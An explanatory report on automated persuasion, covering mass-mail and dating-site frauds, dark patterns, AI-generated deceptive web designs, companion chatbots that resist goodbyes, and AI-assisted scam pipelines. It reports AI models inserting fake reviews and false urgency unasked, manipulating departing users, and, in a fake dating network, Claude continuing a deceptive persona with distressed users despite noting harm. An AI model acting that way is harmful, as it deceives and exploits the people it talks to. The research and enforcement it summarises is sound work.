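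When the detail is equally common in both kinds of message, it doesn't help the reader tell them apart, and the chance stays at the original 1%. Most of the drop happens while the detail is still rare in mass messages. If only a tenth of them contain it, the chance has already fallen to about 7%.

Honest senders also lose credibility, even though they write the same messages as before. If a former classmate wrote unexpectedly and mentioned the school play, a reader could once put the chance that the message was genuine at about 45%. A careful reader should now trust that message no more than any other. Readers who have not noticed the change still estimate 45%, and operators exploit that misplaced trust.

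The calculation holds the number of mass messages constant. If automation also multiplied them by ten, only about 1 in 1,000 messages with a detail would be genuine. The calculation also treats all details alike, though some are much harder to obtain than others. A joke that two friends never wrote down is still good evidence that a message is genuine. The man whose letter mentioned his wife's nonexistent nursing career relied on evidence that a mass mailing could not supply when he announced he would support another candidate, "who I've actually met and who knows me".

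### The "Maria Duval" letters

Templates can also carry outright lies, and one of the largest known cases was run by post. From 1994 to 2014, Patrice Runner, a Canadian and French citizen, ran a scheme that sent Americans letters in the names of two well-known "psychics", Maria Duval and Patrick Guerin. The scheme took more than $175 million from over 1.3 million U.S. victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Sentenced for Operating $175M Psychic Mass-Mailing Fraud Scheme*. Newser's *Man Behind Decadeslong 'Psychic' Scam Learns His Fate* (2023) puts the number of letters at 56 million.

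The letters often described a vision the psychic had supposedly had about the recipient, and promised great wealth and happiness in return for a fee. The vision explained who was writing and why, and made the letter seem written for the recipient alone. Tens of thousands of people received nearly identical letters every week. Runner and his associates got the names of elderly and vulnerable people by renting mailing lists and trading them with other mail frauds.

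After a single payment, a victim received dozens more letters, all supposedly personal. The psychics did not send these letters or see the replies. Victims lost about $135 on average, but some paid dozens of times and lost thousands.

The government first brought a civil case, in which it said the scheme had taken in more than $180 million. The case ended when eight people and companies, including Duval and Guerin, accepted a permanent ban on sending such mail to Americans and on selling the names of people who had responded, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Permanently Shuts Down International “Psychic” Mail Fraud Scheme*. A jury convicted Runner of fraud in 2023, and he received a ten-year prison sentence.

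### Dating sites with invented admirers

Dating sites can simulate personal contact with less effort, because their users are already hoping to hear from strangers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought its first case against a dating site operator in 2014. The company, JDI Dating, ran 18 sites from England. According to the FTC (2014), users who set up a free profile soon received messages from people who seemed to live nearby and want to meet them. To reply, users had to buy a membership for $10 to $30 a month.

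Almost all the messages came from computer-generated profiles that JDI Dating called "Virtual Cupids". The only sign of this on a profile was a small "v" inside a "C", which the company explained only on its terms and conditions page. The FTC's guidance for businesses included a screenshot of one profile with an arrow pointing to the symbol. The company paid $616,165 to settle, and the order required it to tell potential members clearly that they would receive messages from virtual profiles.

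Employees of Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, created 24,414 fake female profiles and wrote to users through them, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary of the FTC's complaint. Another law firm, ZwillGen, reports in its summary of the case that about 16 million of the site's 19 million users were men, which helps explain why the site invented women.

The FTC (2016) alleged that the operators used these "engager profiles" until August 2014 to turn visitors into paying members. The operators agreed to pay about $1.6 million to the FTC and the states. The settlement also covered poor security, which had allowed hackers to publish details of more than 36 million accounts, so the sum is a poor guide to what the fake profiles alone would have cost.

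Neither site needed to know much about its users, because a message from an attractive stranger is normal on a dating site. The Virtual Cupids could start a conversation but didn't need to continue it, since users had to pay before they could reply. Ashley Madison's staff could keep a conversation going by typing replies, much as scam compound workers do, while the fake dating network of 2026 used language models for this.

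### NGL and the anonymous friend

NGL, short for "not gonna lie", is an app that lets users receive anonymous messages from their social media followers through a link they post. It launched in 2021 and had fewer than a thousand downloads in its first six months, according to ZwillGen's account of a later complaint by the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office.

In 2022 NGL began sending its own messages to users. According to the FTC, people who had posted a link received computer-generated messages that appeared to come from real people. CNN's *Popular app banned from hosting young teens in a groundbreaking settlement* (2024) reports that NGL used more than 1,000 different messages and sent them millions of times. Some suggested that a friend had a secret crush on the user, and others that somebody knew what the user had done. The company marketed the app to teenagers, and according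 to the complaint, the messages were written to play on their anxieties and hopes.

A button under each message, labeled "Who sent this?", led to NGL Pro, a subscription that cost up to $9.99 a week. Subscribers got hints, such as the time of the message, the type of phone and a rough location, but not the sender's name. According to Light's *Old MacDonald Had an Engagement Farm*, the hints could be false even when a real person had written the message.

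These messages could pass as coming from friends without any personal details, because users had posted a link inviting their friends to write anonymously. A missing name would make most messages suspicious, but anonymity was the app's purpose. A stock of prewritten messages was enough, without a language model, because nobody had to answer replies.

The FTC's complaint quotes a text message in which an executive reacted to customers' objections with "Lol suckers". NGL and two co-founders agreed in 2024 to pay $5 million, including $4.5 million for refunds, and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18. The order also bars them from misrepresenting who sent a message. Co-founder Joao Figueiredo said the company disputed the findings but thought the agreement was in its interest. The FTC expected to send the refunds in 2026.

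### The US legal test of deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce". The FTC (2016), restating its 1983 policy, considers a practice deceptive if it involves a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers do or decide.

NGL presented the messages as coming from friends or social media contacts. Some messages referred to "one of your friends", and the app's design implied such a sender for the rest.

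It is more open to argument whether this was likely to mislead a reasonable user. Some users became suspicious and a number of reviews called the app a scam, so NGL might have argued that sensible people would soon catch on. But the test requires only that a practice be likely to mislead, and these users had just invited their followers to write to them. Many complained that they had discovered the messages were fake only after paying.

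The representation was material because NGL was selling the identity of the sender, and a teenager who knew that the sender was NGL would have had no reason to buy it. The company settled, so no court ruled on any of these points.

The legal test does not require proof that the sender meant to mislead anyone, so it does not need the premise about the sender's knowledge used in the argument about true sentences. The FTC's 1983 policy statement also covers sellers who leave out information that people need to avoid being misled. A template containing only true sentences could therefore count as deceptive if consumers reasonably took it for one person's message and this affected what they did.

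### Political fundraising emails

Section 5 fits commercial templates much better than political ones. Political campaigns use similar techniques, however. In November 2015, four of the five most-read emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign had the subject line "dinner!", according to data that the marketing firm Return Path gave to NPR (2015). A specialist in campaign email told NPR that effective emails "feel like a human interaction".

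*Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (Mathur et al., 2023) examined more than 300,000 emails that over 3,000 campaigns and organizations sent during the 2020 US elections. It measured how often senders used six tactics to get people to open an email. Three were dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a sender could fill in the "from" field so that a new email looked like part of an ongoing conversation. The other three, which included sensational subject lines, played on curiosity or applied pressure without directly deceiving anyone.

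The median active sender used the deceptive tactics in 5% of emails and the other tactics in 37%. The title's claim that manipulation is the norm therefore rests mainly on clickbait, which some of the philosophers' definitions would not count as manipulation. The false conversation is a clearer case of manipulation because it misrepresents the relationship between sender and reader. Mathur and colleagues also received different versions of emails in different parts of the country, which showed that senders were testing the tactics against each other. They argue that the tactics do the most harm to people with little experience of digital technology.

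These figures come from campaigns before language models were in wide use. In an early experiment in 2023, AI-generated fundraising emails raised 3.5 times as much per hour of work, according to *Democratic Campaigns Expand Use of AI Tools for Outreach and Fundraising*. This figure reflects saved labour, so the emails may not have been more persuasive.

Since 2025, campaigns have been making this saving part of their routine work. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) mentions Quiller, a fundraising platform meant to cut the time staff spend on emails and texts, and DonorAtlas, which automates research on potential donors. By April 2026, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee was using AI to find new small donors, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Research tools supply the personal details, and writing tools draft the message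 around them. Neither kind of tool makes a message deceptive, but together they make personal detail cheaper for every sender, as in the calculation above.

The bigger change is that campaigns can now automate their replies to voters. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, describes companies that train bots to text voters in a candidate's voice. A person nearly always writes the opening message, and the bot takes over if the voter replies. Marty Santalucia, a partner in one such company, said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which would be between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 of the people contacted. The company had sent 2.5 million texts by July 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. The bots also record what each voter cares about, for use in later messages. Campaigns use the bots mostly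 to win votes, and Javaid gives no figures for donations.

Some Democrats are trying to clean up fundraising on their own side. Josh Nelson, who runs the progressive advertising platform Civic Shout, told Campaigns & Elections for its article *Democrats Reckon With Digital Fundraising Tactics Ahead of 2026* that more campaigns and committees were criticizing their colleagues' deceptive appeals. He thought consultants, vendors and donors would all have to help.

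North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell voters in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. Josh Justice, who runs a company that provides texting software for human volunteers, thinks such a notice makes AI texting much better but "defeats the purpose". Campaigns started texting so that people could reach voters directly, and a voter who reads the notice knows that no person is writing the messages.

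## Dark patterns and deception built into products

Unlike a campaign that texts voters, which starts with a list of people to contact, an online shop can pressure people without knowing who they are, because the pressure is part of the page. For example, a shop might show a ten-minute countdown to the end of an offer but restart the countdown whenever someone reloads the page, which misleads everyone who believes the deadline.

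Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) defines them as interface designs that benefit an online service by coercing, steering or deceiving users into decisions they might not make if fully informed and able to choose something else. Some researchers now prefer "deceptive design".

### Types of dark pattern

Mathur and colleagues found 1,818 dark patterns in a survey of about 11,000 shopping websites. The table groups most of them by how they work and also includes nagging, which was not one of the survey's categories.

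| Type | How it works | Example | Number in the survey |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Hiding information | Leaves out or delays something buyers would want to know | A florist adds a handling charge just before payment | 19 |
| False urgency | Gives buyers a reason to hurry that may not exist | A countdown clock, or a claim that stock is low | 1,160 |
| Obstruction | Makes it hard to leave or undo something | Customers can join online but have to phone to cancel | 31 |
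| Nagging | Repeats a request after the user has refused | An app asks to send notifications every time it opens | – |
| Shaming | Makes refusal embarrassing | To decline a discount, customers must click a button saying they enjoy paying more | 169 |
| Preselected choices | Relies on people to leave the settings alone | A ticked box adds a charger to the basket | 74 |

Most of the other 365 were messages about what other customers were viewing or buying. The urgency figure includes clocks and stock counts that may have been accurate, and the figure for preselected choices includes some cases where the site pressed customers to buy a more expensive version.

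Ordinary marketing also tries to get people to buy, but Mathur and colleagues do not count a returns policy or extra product photographs as dark patterns, because these may persuade shoppers but do not subvert their decisions. Some designs are harder to classify because they are honest on one site and dishonest on another. A countdown, for example, gives shoppers useful information if the sale really does end at midnight.

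A dark pattern on a checkout page puts the same pressure on everyone who reaches the page, whereas the sender of a manipulative message chooses who gets it and can tailor it to them. The company may simply have kept whichever version of the page sold more, without meaning to mislead anyone. NGL used both methods by putting a subscription button under its invented messages.

### Evidence from before language models

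*Deceived by Design* (2018), an early study of dark patterns by the Norwegian Consumer Council, examined how Google, Facebook and Windows 10 used default settings and the wording of choices to make privacy-friendly options harder to use.

To measure how common dark patterns were on shopping sites, Mathur and colleagues wrote a program that visited 53,180 product pages on 11,286 English-language sites, put products in the basket and tried to reach the checkout. The program split the pages into about 13 million pieces of text and grouped similar ones, and the researchers searched the groups for dark patterns. They found at least one on about 11% of the sites, and popular sites were more likely to have them.

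The true figure was probably higher. The program analyzed only text, so it missed designs that rely on color or size, and it did not test canceling an order or closing an account.

The researchers also tested some of the designs for deception. They checked sites with changing displays, such as countdowns, every four hours for five days. They found 234 deceptive designs on 183 sites. Some shops may not have built these themselves, because 22 outside companies supplied dark patterns as ready-made add-ons, and two of them openly advertised features that could show false messages.

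In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested whether dark patterns work by offering American adults a dubious identity-protection service. People who saw a mild set of dark patterns were more than twice as likely to sign up as people who saw a plain offer, and those who saw an aggressive set were almost four times as likely. Only the aggressive designs made people angry. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild designs.

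In another experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked especially well, while urgent messages to act now did not increase sales. Urgency was by far the most common type of dark pattern in the survey of shopping sites, so the number of dark patterns on a site is a poor measure of how much they affect customers.

### Deceptive designs written by AI

Many people now ask a language model to write their web pages. The model has learned from existing websites, including those with dark patterns, and can reproduce these patterns without being asked.

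In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2024), Krauß, McGill and colleagues asked 20 people to build pages for an imaginary shoe shop with ChatGPT. The participants used neutral language, such as asking for more people to sign up to a newsletter. All 20 websites had at least one deceptive design, such as fake customer reviews or a countdown timer, and the average was five. ChatGPT gave only one disclaimer in the study, and only four participants raised concerns about the results.

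The requests were neutral about method but set a business goal. A larger study, Chen, Shen and colleagues' *Deception at Scale* (2025), tested how much such a goal matters. Four leading 2025 models each wrote 15 parts of a shopping site, such as a search panel or a form for cancelling membership. Each model wrote every part six times under each of three sets of instructions, which made 1,080 versions in all. People with a background in interaction design then checked every version.

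At least one deceptive design appeared in 55.8% of the parts. The rate was 52.5% when the instructions set no priority and 68.3% when they told the model to maximize things like sales and time on the site. It was 46.7% when they told the model to make the design easy to use, but the difference from the rate with no priority was not statistically significant. All 72 banners advertising deals had a deceptive design, compared with 5.6% of the search panels.

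Chen and colleagues then tried to bring the rate down, using two of the models and six of the parts. The rate fell from 54.2% to 48.6% when they told the models to avoid deceptive designs, to 45.8% when they also spelled out what to avoid, and to 38.9% when they listed values such as privacy and informed consent. These differences could have been due to chance (p = 0.21). With only 72 parts in each group, the study may have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

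The 55.8% figure depends on a broad definition of deceptive design. About a fifth of the designs counted as deceptive used color to encourage a choice, such as a red button meant to create urgency. Another 114 omitted information, often by not explaining on a sign-up form how the shop would use people's data. On a finished site, that explanation might appear elsewhere on the page.

The checkers also relied on the models' own accounts of their designs, which helped them find problems that were not visible, such as a sign-up box that would appear without any way to close it. But a model's explanation for choosing a color may be a plausible reason made up afterwards. The figure is therefore a better estimate of the share of parts that a careful designer would want to review than of the share that would deceive customers.

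Chen and colleagues also suggest that AI uses visual tricks more than human designers do, but the comparison with the 2019 survey is unreliable because the survey's program could not detect color. Visual tricks made up 63% of the deceptive designs in their study and under 6% in the survey.

### When the conversation is the design

A chatbot can steer people through what it writes, without any misleading buttons. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, made the first large test of this, a set of 660 prompts written to bring out six kinds of behavior:

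- favoring the products of the company that made the model
- building a false friendship to keep the user coming back
- reinforcing the user's opinions at the expense of honesty
- presenting itself as a person
- producing harmful content
- changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it.

The researchers gave the prompts to 14 models and had three language models judge the replies. On average, 48% of the replies showed the behavior the prompt tested for. The rate was 79% for changing the meaning of a text and 13% for reinforcing opinions. Individual models ranged from 30% to 61%.

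The prompts behind the 48% figure were designed to provoke bad behavior, so the figure does not describe everyday use. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. A test like this also cannot show whether anyone is manipulated, because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, that depends on how a person responds.

Kran and colleagues also could not systematically test chatbots with private system prompts, which is how most businesses use them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines these chatbots and reports that plug-ins from outside suppliers run on more than 10,000 websites, many of them handling customer service. A shop controls its own chatbot, so it doesn't need to hack anything to give it a sales goal that customers never see. Developers train models to put the system prompt ahead of the user's requests, so a customer who asks for impartial advice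 may not get it.

A chatbot with a hidden goal can give each customer different advice that is fluent and reasonable on its own, so the bias may be visible only across many conversations. A countdown clock is easier to study because it looks the same to every visitor, and a researcher can record it and check it again later.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends, partners or supportive listeners. Most earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so they gain from keeping people in conversation.

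Some users say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, as they would to a person, which gives the app a chance to respond before they go. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer collections. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

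To see what apps do with that chance, the researchers had a language model play the user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies and judged 59% manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They found no manipulative replies on Flourish, a wellness app. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

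The most common manipulative reply suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others claimed that the chatbot would suffer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In some, the chatbot role-played holding the user back.

The audit does not show that the companies planned these replies. Character.ai, for example, hosts user-created characters, and a clingy goodbye may come from how someone wrote the character. Flourish shows that a companion app can do without such replies, but it had no paid extras to sell at the time.

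De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a prewritten goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
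|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Acts out holding the user back | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The hint worked best because it made people curious. Anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies, as people wrote back to object. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. The researchers suggest that guilt may need a closer relationship than one conversation can create, so the result may not hold for someone who has used a companion for months.

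Many people kept writing out of politeness. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. One person reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

The extra time was at most about a minute and a half. But people who read the imaginary company's hint were no more likely to say they would quit than those who read the neutral reply, even though they rated the hint as more manipulative. A company that responded only to complaints would drop the clingy replies and keep the hint. Luguri and Strahilevitz had found much the same with their mild and aggressive designs, which suggests that companies reacting to customer anger would drop only the crudest tricks.

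### Is "dark pattern" just a name for designs that critics dislike?

Some of this research gives sceptics reason to think that "dark pattern" covers whatever a critic dislikes. DarkBench counts helping with a crime as a dark pattern, although a user who asks for that help is getting what they want. Chen and colleagues count bright buttons as one too. Their checkers disagreed a lot at first about what was deceptive, and reached good agreement (an average of 0.82, where 1 is perfect) after writing detailed rules. But agreement on how to apply the rules doesn't show whether the designs harm anyone.

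The objection is weakest where a design makes a false claim. A countdown clock that restarts gives a false end time for the offer, even if countdown clocks are acceptable in general. Only 234 of the 1,818 designs in the 2019 survey (about 13%) failed a test for such claims. But the researchers could test only displays that changed over time, so some of the remaining designs may also have made false claims.

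Other designs contain no false statements. Researchers can test these in an experiment that compares people who see the design with similar people who don't, as Luguri and Strahilevitz did. To show manipulation, researchers also need some evidence that people misunderstood the choice, regretted it or did not want the result, because changes that aren't manipulative, such as a lower price, also affect what people choose.

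The goodbye experiments come close to providing this. People stayed longer after the hint without expecting to enjoy the conversation more, and many who kept writing repeated that they wanted to go. But the participants were paid to chat and sent a goodbye the researchers had written. The researchers also didn't ask them later whether they regretted staying.

Asking people whether they noticed a trick is not a good substitute for watching what they do. *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment with live AI conversations, suggests that recognizing a dark pattern may be separate from resisting it. For example, someone can see that a chatbot is stalling and still ask what it was going to say.

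This evidence justifies calling false countdown clocks, hidden charges and hard-to-cancel subscriptions dark patterns. There is also a good case for including the goodbye hint. The case for including a red button is much weaker, at least until someone shows that it leads people to buy things they did not want.

### The Digital Fairness Act and US enforcement

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Digital Services Act contains similar wording, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by other EU laws. The new ban would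 apply to every business that sells to consumers through an online interface.

The proposal also includes a blacklist of designs that would be illegal in all circumstances, so regulators would not have to argue about whether each one was manipulative. The list would ban false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The Commission could add designs to the list without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but think it should cover offline practices too. They also say it remains to be seen how well the proposal would protect consumers in relation to AI agents.

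The Commission could itself investigate some widespread violations and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's impact assessment included the option of a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the Act's article on advertising omits it. The Act is not yet law because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to take positions. The rules would not apply until 12 months after the Act came into force.

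In the United States, enforcement relies largely on older and more general laws, although California's Privacy Rights Act of 2020 names dark patterns and forbids companies to use them to obtain consent. At the federal level, the FTC relies on its power to act against deceptive practices, as it did with JDI Dating and NGL, and on a law on online subscriptions. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle FTC charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without their clear consent and made it hard to cancel.

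Two months earlier, a federal appeals court had struck down the FTC's "click to cancel" rule on procedural grounds. The rule would have required businesses to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up for it. Without it, the agency had to show that each company's cancellation process broke existing law.

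## How an automated persuasion pipeline works and what it costs

A persuasion pipeline is an organised sequence that finds targets, contacts them, builds trust, makes a request and records the result. The operators of scams and covert campaigns usually have to find their targets, and many organise the work much as a sales department would. Automation makes some stages of the pipeline far cheaper than others, which changes whom operators consider worth pursuing.

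### The stages of a pipeline

OpenAI divides scams into three steps. In the "ping", the scammer contacts a stranger. In the "zing", the scammer stirs up a strong emotion, such as attraction, excitement about a profit or alarm about an unpaid bill. In the "sting", the scammer takes the money. Research on romance-baiting uses the terms hook, line and sinker for much the same sequence. A large campaign also needs to find targets beforehand and keep records afterwards, which neither set of names covers.

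| Stage | OpenAI's term | Romance-baiting term | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | – | – | Staff choose an audience, and an advertising system, a contact list or a model that reads social media supplies the people |
| First contact | Ping | Hook | Workers, a chatbot or bulk-messaging software |
| Building trust | Zing | Line | Workers, a model, or workers who choose between a model's suggestions |
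| Making the request | Sting | Sinker | Often a more senior worker, sometimes just a payment screen |
| Recording the result | – | – | Managers, with software or a model that writes reports |

Some scams combine the stages. A text message that offers high pay for very little work makes contact and creates excitement at the same time. Romance-baiting spreads the stages over weeks. Outsiders rarely see a whole romance-baiting conversation because few victims keep or publish one.

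Researchers at the University of California San Diego built a system called Chatterbox, in which a language model plays potential victims and waits for scammers to write. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day conversation in which the model played Jason, a 53-year-old software engineer. The scammer, who claimed to be a Ukrainian beautician, began by complimenting Jason's social media posts. After five days and only about a dozen messages, the scammer asked to move to a private messaging app.

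There the scammer checked in every day, sent photographs and chatted about meals and exercise. When Jason mentioned his bedtime, the scammer claimed to keep almost the same hours. The scammer first brought up Bitcoin by sending a link to a magazine, then mentioned a family member's expertise and later offered to teach Jason how to invest. On day 12 the scammer pressed him to install a fraudulent trading app. According to Spokoyny and colleagues, some scammers of this kind never ask for money and instead lead victims to ask if they can invest.

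The stages are much the same when the operator wants information. Anthropic describes an operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that tried to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur armed units. The operator collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups. Claude, Anthropic's model, then helped profile people who might be open to an approach because of money troubles, separation from their families or disillusionment. It drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, which the operator did not speak, and translated the replies as they arrived. Claude refused some requests, including one for fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic suspects the operator meant to hand the recruits over to a human case officer.

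### A dating network that charged for messages

In April 2026, Anthropic found a fake dating network that it labeled GTG-15001. The prefix stands for "Generative Threat Group", and Anthropic gives it to each actor it catches misusing its models. The China-based app studio behind the network ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the United States and advertised them as fully human.

Over two weeks, its 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to 25,000 people. That is about 94 messages per person, or between six and seven a day, and roughly 500 from each persona. The number per person probably varied widely, since some people must have left after a few messages while others kept writing.

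Users swiped through a feed in which about three in four profiles were AI personas. The rest belonged to the gig workers, whom the studio paid for each video call, follow and message. The workers' messages were largely automated too. A small model from another company proposed three replies, and the worker tapped one. If the worker was too slow, an automatic reply from Claude went out instead. A user could therefore speak to a real person on video, feel reassured, and return to a chat written by a model.

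Matching and messaging used up a quota, which users could refill with coins bought in the app. The studio could collect small payments for as long as a user wanted to keep talking, so it didn't need a conventional sting. Its personas had to hold a user's interest through repeated refills, whereas JDI Dating's Virtual Cupids only had to sell a membership.

Other software made the apps look busy by generating fake likes and profile visitors. It also showed prerecorded "video" when no worker was available, and tracked which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot.

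Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the fraud. The studio instructed each persona to hide that it was automated, deflect requests for photos or video calls, and move through a fixed series of conversational stages. The system prompt still read like one for an ordinary role-play or companion app, where an instruction to stay in character does no harm if users know they are chatting with software. These users did not know because the advertising had promised them real people. The text Claude received included neither the advertising nor the coin sales, so each conversation looked like harmless flirtation.

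In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude did mention the harm in its written reasoning. In some of these, the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude did not refuse and kept replying in persona.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) included an earlier romance scam bot on Telegram that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers to use. GTG-15001 ran the conversations itself, at a much larger scale. Anthropic does not report how much users spent, so the case is better evidence that one studio can run such a network than that the network made much money.

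### A sales team with a chatbot

The Indonesian romance scam, which OpenAI calls Operation "Date Bait", relied less on automation and more on staff, who worked in departments called Lead Generation, Reception Team and Supervisor Team. OpenAI compares their workflow to a programme for cold sales calls.

To start the scam, staff used ChatGPT to write adverts for an upmarket dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. A chatbot receptionist gave each man a promotional code and a tracking link and sent him to Telegram. The messages there became increasingly romantic and sexual, and invited him to join a dating platform. The platform had a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulating invented clients on winning prizes and completing "missions".

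The receptionist then passed the man to a "mentor", a worker who urged him to complete missions of his own. Each cost more than the last. He might have to buy a VIP card, pay to support a woman in a competition or put down a hotel deposit.

The scammers called the final, larger payment the "kill". They invented a fee, such as a verification deposit, to get it. Once a victim had sent as much as he could, they blocked him and marked the case as closed. In one letter, they told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data-processing error. That was about $1,200 at the exchange rate of the time, although OpenAI's report gives $12,000, apparently by mistake.

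The operation also used ChatGPT to analyse accounts, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and write daily reports. The reports listed each target, the staff assigned to him and his "kill value", the scammers' estimate of how much they could take from him at the end. These estimates would have helped supervisors decide which targets deserved more of their workers' time. In a different kind of crime, a data thief whom Anthropic caught in 2025 had a model read stolen financial records to set the ransom.

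Nearly everything known about Date Bait's results comes from what the scammers typed or pasted into ChatGPT. These unverified inputs suggest they were taking thousands of dollars a day, and OpenAI thinks they were probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. If, for example, they took $3,000 a day from 300 victims a month, the average loss would be about $300 per victim.

The scammers were candid with ChatGPT in some ways. A few said they worked in scams, and one who wanted tax advice gave "scammer" as an occupation. They had little reason to deceive a tool they were using to do their accounts. But a worker who reports to a supervisor has a reason to exaggerate, and a kill value records what the scammers hoped to take. Their inputs also leave out any work they did without ChatGPT.

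### Finding an audience

An operator can use AI to produce large amounts of text and still reach almost no one. Anthropic describes another case, GTG-54002, in which a network of about 70 fake news sites carried 8,913 articles but drew little audience. Readers had no particular reason to visit these sites, whereas people who installed the fake dating apps were looking for someone to talk to.

OpenAI draws a similar conclusion from the batch of AI-written posts whose view counts varied so widely. A model had written all of them, so the use of AI could not explain the difference, and OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more. This comparison does not show whether human writers would have done better or worse with the same accounts.

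The choice of audience also matters. An earlier romance-baiting network often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their posts about golf. OpenAI believes that distribution plays a significant part in a scam's success however much AI the scammers use, but warns that its evidence is too fragmentary to compare scams reliably.

Distribution probably matters most at the first stage. Adverts brought men to Klub Romantis, but a person or a program still had to talk to them until they paid. A fake news article works if someone reads and believes it, while a persona also has to answer whatever the target writes next. The quality of the text is therefore likely to matter more in a long conversation than in a post, though OpenAI's finding about posts does not show how much more.

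### Which targets are worth pursuing

In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why so many scam emails used a story that most people already knew was a fraud, when a less notorious one would surely have fooled more people. The emails promised a share of an African fortune in return for an advance payment, much like the older Spanish prisoner scam.

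Herley argues that fooling more people at the start can be expensive. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but somebody has to deal with every reply. A believable email would attract many people who become suspicious and drop out after the scammer has spent hours on them. An absurd email puts most of these people off immediately, so fewer people reply, but a larger share of them go on to pay.

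The same reasoning gives a rule for deciding whether to pursue a target. Let *p* be the chance that the target eventually pays, *G* the gain if that happens, and *C* the cost of pursuing the target. Pursuit is worthwhile on average if:

p × G > C, or equivalently p > C / G

If, for example, a successful scam brings in $2,000 and each pursuit costs $100 in labour, pursuing someone is profitable on average only if they have a better than 5% chance of paying. If the cost falls to $10, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

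The effect on a whole population can be much larger than the tenfold change in cost. Suppose, again for illustration, that 10,000 people answer a first message and fall into three groups.

| Chance of paying | People | Expected gain per person | Worth pursuing at $100? | Worth pursuing at $10? | Expected victims if pursued |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---:|
| 10% | 100 | $200 | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| 2% | 900 | $40 | No | Yes | 18 |
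| 0.6% | 9,000 | $12 | No | Yes | 54 |

If pursuing each person costs $100, a scammer who pursues all 10,000 would spend $1 million to take $164,000. The scammer can profit only by picking out the 100 most promising people, and uses the absurd email to find them. If the cost falls to $10 each, pursuing everybody costs $100,000 and leaves a profit of $64,000. The scammer then no longer has to tell the groups apart, and can use a believable opening that appeals to all of them.

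The expected number of victims rises from 10 to 82, and most of the 82 come from the group individually least likely to pay. The number of people who go through the false relationship without paying rises from 90 to 9,918.

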